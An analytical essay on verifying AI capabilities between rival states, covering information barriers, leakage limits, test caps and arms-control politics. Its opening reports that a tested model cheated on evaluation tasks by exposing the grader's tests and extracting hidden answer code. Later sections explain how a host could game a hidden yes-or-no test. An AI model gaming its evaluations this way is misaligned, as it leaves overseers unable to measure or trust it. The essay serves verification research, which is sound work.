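METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, often expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its submissions to expose the tests METR would use to mark them, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer.

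| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, and 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly, and counting it as a success may overestimate the model. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

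Suppose two states had agreed on a limit of 50 hours, and a sealed program had to report whether GPT-5.6 Sol was under it. The program would report yes with METR's usual rule and no with either of the other two. The inspector would see one lamp in each case and would not know that the result depended on the rule, or that the model had cheated. A program that counted only right answers would not detect the cheating either. If the agreement concerned hacking, the two sides might also want to treat the cheating as evidence, because extracting hidden code from a test environment is close to the skill they are trying to measure.

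METR called none of the figures robust and did not rely on them. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A barrier that released only the time-horizon result would leave the inspector without that evidence. OpenAI had also given METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model and a guide to setting up the software, which a host hoping for a low score would be unlikely to offer.

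### Three ways to run a hidden test

The simplest design is a sealed automated elicitor, a program that contains the inspector's prompts, tools and simulated targets and runs for an agreed time. The inspector could include an AI model to read the host model's failures and write new prompts. This would restore some of a human tester's ability to repair faults and follow leads, but it would put the inspector's own valuable weights inside the enclave. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both sides trusted could conduct evaluations and reveal only the result, but say this would require favourable developments in AI technology.

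The host has a different worry, that the hidden tools in a sealed elicitor might do the hacking and the result would be credited to the host's model. The two sides could check this by running the same elicitor on an older public model. If that model also broke into the target, the tools probably did most of the hacking.

Fine-tuning behind the barrier would follow the blue team's method. The inspector would seal a few solved examples in the enclave, which would train a copy of the host's model on them, test it at intervals and record its best score. This procedure suits a barrier because nobody needs to watch it. But enough training can teach a model a skill it never had, so the two sides would have to agree on the number of examples and the amount of training. They could also give an older public model the same training to see how much the examples alone could teach, which would be a partial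 guide to what the host's model already knew.

A panel that both sides trust could act as the information barrier. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who could see the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needed to know. They expect political resistance, because the model's owner would have to give up some control. A physicist did this job for warheads at Burghfield in 2008, but only between allies. Two rivals would have to choose panel members from both countries or from a third one and let them work on a guarded machine.

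The panel could repair faults, pursue near misses and decide whether an attempt was cheating. However, its members would remember the prompts that worked, and no procedure can erase their memory the way a chip can erase its key. The two sides could reduce the risk by letting the members see the test but not the weights. The panel would also need the right to publish its conclusions. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

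### What each design could establish

The sealed elicitor works best for showing that a model crosses a threshold. One success under an open grading rule may be enough, and the inspector can use the run on an older model to answer the objection that the tools, not the model, produced the success. The host might still ask the inspector to repeat the success on new targets, but each extra answer could reveal a little more about the model or the test.

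If a sealed elicitor finds nothing, the result means more to the inspector than to anyone else. The inspector wrote the program and knows how good its methods are, but other governments see only that a secret program found nothing. The host can't judge how hard the inspector tried either, so it can't use the result to persuade its allies that its model is safe.

Fine-tuning gives better evidence that a model is below a threshold than that it is above one. A model that still fails after training on correct solutions probably lacks the skill, or would at least need much more work to show it. If the model passes, the host can object that the inspector taught it the skill. That objection would fail if the agreement defined the threshold in terms of what a model can do after a stated amount of training. This definition makes sense if the host state holds the weights and could do the same training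 itself.

A panel could give evidence for either claim, and it might be the only workable choice for open-ended skills such as planning a chemical attack, where no program can grade the answers reliably. The panel could also explain that a result was inconclusive or depended on how it treated cheating. But even a panel with months to work could conclude only that the methods it tried had failed. The blue team's mistakes with Cedar and Oak also show why experienced testers' confidence should not be treated as proof.

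## What a yes-or-no answer still reveals

Even a barrier that perfectly hid the host's weights and the inspector's methods would reveal something about the host's model through its answer. Zero-knowledge methods have the same limit, because they hide everything except the conclusion. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses whether an employer could check an AI-drafted assessment of an employee's fitness for work without seeing the medical records. Even if that were possible, the employer would still learn whether the employee was fit.

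### What one bit can carry

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, which is enough to choose between two possibilities. The host won't lose its model's weights through these answers. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters contains 8 trillion bits. If an inspector somehow used each answer to copy one bit of the weights, copying them all would take 8 trillion tests, or about 22 billion years at one test a day.

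Short secrets, such as a 256-bit encryption key, are less safe. If the inspector's hidden program could read the key, it could use the lamp to show one bit of the key per test instead of the test result, revealing the whole key in 256 tests. The host must therefore ensure that the program can access only the model. The length of the test could also leak information. If the inspector could distinguish 1,024 possible finishing times, each test could leak another ten bits, so the barrier should always run for the same agreed time.

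No useful check can avoid leaking something. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) deals with proving that a person, not a machine, wrote a text. It includes a formula for the least that a check of this kind must leak when the checker starts out thinking that acceptance and rejection are equally justified:

leak ≥ 1 − h(((1 − β) + α) ÷ 2)

Here α is the chance that the check accepts a false claim, β is the chance that it accepts a true one, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty in bits. If the check is right 95 percent of the time for both true and false claims, it leaks at least 0.71 bits. A check that answered by coin toss would leak nothing, but the checker wouldn't learn anything from it. The same reasoning applies to a test of an AI model.

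### Finding a score with five answers

One answer tells a rival only which side of a threshold the model is on. If the inspector can choose a new threshold each time, a few answers are enough to locate the score. Suppose the host's model scores 58 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Threshold | Does the model reach it? | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Yes | 50 to 100 |
| 75 | No | 50 to 75 |
| 62.5 | No | 50 to 62.5 |
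| 56.25 | Yes | 56.25 to 62.5 |
| 59.375 | No | 56.25 to 59.375 |

Each answer halves the remaining range, so a 100-point range shrinks to about three points after five answers and to less than one after seven. An inspector who could reset the mass threshold on a warhead barrier could use the same method to estimate how much plutonium the host's warhead contains. Warhead negotiators avoid this by fixing the threshold in advance, and AI negotiators could do the same.

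Even with a fixed threshold, an inspector can learn more by repeating the test with different questions. Suppose each test has 100 tasks and the threshold is 50 correct answers. A model that solves 45 percent of such tasks on average will reach the threshold by luck in about 18 percent of tests, while one that solves 35 percent will do so in fewer than 1 percent. If a model reached the threshold in five or six of 30 tests, the inspector could conclude that its true score was about 45 percent.

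Testing each new version of a model also reveals how fast the host is progressing. A warhead design stays the same, so a rival learns little new from later inspections, but each AI test adds a dated result to the history of the host's models. In *Proving the Negative*, which discusses monitoring the chips that train AI models, Daley (2026) warns that a series of summary reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, power use and hiring records, and analyse them again later with better AI.

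Interrupted tests can also leak information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies overseeing AI systems by having them argue with each other, and concludes that even accurate transcripts can gradually disclose a lot. It recommends counting what aborted runs reveal too. If the host switches off an enclave halfway through a test, the inspector learns at least that the host wanted to stop.

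### How a host can learn a hidden test

A host can use the same halving trick to learn about the inspector's test. Suppose the test uses only one of 32 kinds of hacking task, and the host's model is good at all of them. The host trains a copy to fail at 16 kinds and submits it. If the lamp shows the copy is under the threshold, the test must use one of those 16 kinds. After five submissions, the host knows which one. It can then present a version that fails at that kind but keeps the other 31 skills.

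A test that mixes many kinds of task makes halving much harder, but the host may be able to pass without learning anything about the test. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of such tasks, and the host needs it to score under 50 on a test of 100. The model has about a 1.7 percent chance of scoring that low by luck. If the host submits 50 versions that each solve a different random selection of tasks, the chance that at least one scores under 50 is about 58 percent.

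Adaptive data analysis, a field between statistics and computer science, studies what happens when people keep using the same data and choose each new question in light of the earlier answers. One of its methods is to count the different ways the answers could have turned out. Suppose the inspector draws *n* test questions at random from a large pool. The chance that a model chosen beforehand scores at least a fraction *d* below its average on the whole pool is at most e^(−2nd²). If the host has already received *k* yes-or-no answers, these could have come out in 2ᵏ ways, and each could have led it to submit a different final model. The chance that the final score is misleading by at least *d* is therefore at most:

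2ᵏ × e^(−2nd²)

With 2,000 questions and a margin of five points, the limit after ten answers is about 5 percent. After 15 answers it exceeds 100 percent, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. With 4,000 questions, the limit would be about 5 percent after 24 answers. If the barrier showed the exact number of correct answers out of 2,000, the guarantee would vanish after two answers, so showing only a yes or no protects the inspector's test as well as the host's model.

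The formula gives the worst case, and a real host might learn more slowly. It also covers only scores that mislead because of the particular questions in the test. A host that works out what the whole pool is like can train its model to fail every question in it, and a larger test drawn from the same pool would not help.

### Fresh questions, a cap and noise

If the inspector uses new questions for every test, the host can't use earlier answers to find out what is in the next one. Good questions are expensive, though, especially if they depend on undisclosed software flaws. The host could also still pass by chance. If it submitted 50 versions, it would have a 58 percent chance of at least one passing.

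A cap on tests makes the host less likely to succeed by luck. With three attempts instead of 50, its chance in that example falls to about 5 percent. The cap also protects the host, because three answers from one lamp can reveal at most three bits. It would have to apply to the host as a whole rather than to each model, since changing one weight creates a model with a new fingerprint.

A cap seems to conflict with the FlexHEG proposal to test models automatically during training. A weekly test over six months would give 26 answers, too many to stay within the 5 percent limit even with the 4,000-question test. But if training must stop the first time the model crosses the threshold, the 26 tests have only 27 possible sequences of results, instead of about 67 million. With the 2,000-question test, the chance that any of the 26 scores is five points too low is then at most about 0.1 percent.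 The two sides could therefore allow frequent tests if the host may not try again after a failure.

The barrier could also add a small random number to the score before comparing it with the threshold. Differential privacy measures the protection this gives with a parameter, ε, which limits how much any single item in the data can affect the chance of each answer. At ε = 0.1, changing one test question could raise or lower the chance of a green lamp by a factor of at most about 1.1. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) cites a general way to make yes-or-no tests of statistical data private, which needs at most 1/ε times as many samples. If the same limit applied to an AI test, an inspector who needed 200 questions without the added noise might need up to 2,000 at ε = 0.1.

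Noise causes some wrong answers. If the random number is typically about five points, a model five points under the threshold would wrongly fail about one test in six. Anyone who could repeat the test many times could average out the noise, so noise must be combined with a limit on the number of tests.

### Measuring the leak

Daley points to recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce information leakage in six bounded AI verification tasks. He cautions that this work does not show that a whole monitoring system could limit leaks to a hostile state, which could repeat its queries and combine the results with its own intelligence.

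*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* measures a different leak, in which a host smuggles the results of undeclared work out of a monitored data centre. All traffic passes through a device that records commitments to the encrypted data. The inspector then picks an output at random, and the host must show that a permitted calculation predicts it well.

A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 could carry up to 16 bits of smuggled data. If the permitted calculation gives the observed token a 50 percent chance, only one bit remains unexplained. The two sides could limit such leaks in bits, much as warhead negotiators set a limit on plutonium in grams.

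### Why states refuse to be watched

Even a few leaked bits could show a rival that the host is weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of exposure is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Fear of cheating alone does not explain this, because a state could prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access. But inspectors who can see that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement works only if inspectors get enough access to detect cheating but not enough to give their side too great a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

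Coe and Vaynman express the problem as a game in which state B may arm in secret and state A tries to detect it. If B admits no inspectors, an agreement is possible only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that one attempt to arm succeeds, τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and *k* is what the attempt costs B. G is what B gains by becoming armed instead of being caught and punished. S is the value that the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war, which A can use to reward B for complying. δ is slightly less than 1 and discounts the future.

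Suppose λ is 0.1, *k* is 1, G is 60, S is 10 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. The right side is 5, so A must detect at least 44 percent of unsuccessful attempts. If satellites and spies detect only 20 percent, B will cheat. Inspections might raise the figure to 60 percent, which would be enough if they had no other effect. But what the inspectors learn may also improve A's prospects in a war, and A may then prefer to break the agreement to exploit its advantage.

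Coe and Vaynman's historical cases show that a state with nothing to hide may still refuse inspections. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein's government. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which each side could count through espionage. Coe and Vaynman explain most Cold War agreements the same way, because those agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

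The British case is the most relevant to a yes-or-no test. An information barrier protects secrets about how a weapon works, but Britain most wanted to hide its weakness. An AI developer that has fallen behind may similarly fear a result showing that its best model is below the threshold, even if the inspector learns nothing else. Testing both sides at once could reduce this problem, but the weaker side would still have more to lose.

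### Better monitoring and harder bargaining

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools such as small satellites and AI, which can let states see more from outside, don't always make arms control easier, because they can also make espionage more effective. Daley extends this argument to agreements about AI. He considers a treaty that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of computing.

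A training cluster is easy to notice, but the same cluster may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley expects a host that fears what an inspector could infer to release less data, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which makes the host more afraid. Better analysis may resolve some of the doubt, but it also lets inspectors infer more about everything else. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder.

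Daley illustrates the politics of verification with the negotiations on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed some on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. The example supports Daley's point that technology can't decide how much verification is enough, but better seismographs did not cause the disagreement. The evidence for a full cycle in which better monitoring defeats an agreement is still mostly theoretical.

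Daley also treats domestic politics as an independent obstacle to arms control, whereas Coe and Vaynman think it is an obstacle only because the conflict between transparency and security is usually severe. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a barrier that leaked very little would also weaken the domestic opposition, but on Daley's view opponents could still argue about whether the test was hard enough.

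### The case for narrow answers

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic. He argues that both sides can check that a program, unlike a human inspector, retains only the agreed result. He draws on *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Like Scher and Thiergart, he doubts that existing enclaves could withstand attacks by a great power, and he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

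Daley wants a similar property, which he calls filterability. The compliance answer should be separable from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the inspector collected, kept and disclosed. But he regards filterability as unproven against a hostile state. It also applies only to information the inspector doesn't need, and the inspector may need the very fact the host wants to hide, which is its exact position relative to the threshold.

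Narrow answers also make it harder to settle a dispute. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a cheating host could pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, while an inspector who treated every bug as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. It recommends agreeing in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more, that ends by attributing the anomaly to either error or malice. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that produces its disclosures inside an auditing environment. Two rivals might agree on steps like these:

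| What the barrier releases | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| One lamp | 1 bit |
| The lamp from a second test with fresh questions | 1 more bit |
| Which of four bands the score is in | 2 bits |
| The exact score, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 bits |
| A transcript of a million tokens, at 16 bits each | 16 million bits |

The first four steps together reveal fewer than a dozen bits, so a host could probably accept them. The transcript is more than two million times as large as the exact score and would also expose the inspector's prompts to anyone allowed to read it. Before asking for the transcript, the inspector could look for evidence elsewhere, such as the power readings and staff interviews that Baker and colleagues propose.

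They also suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation rules can. This would discourage a host from stopping at whichever step suited it. But Iraq's refusals misled other governments about its weapons, and a host with a compliant model might also refuse to hand over a transcript that would reveal how the model works.
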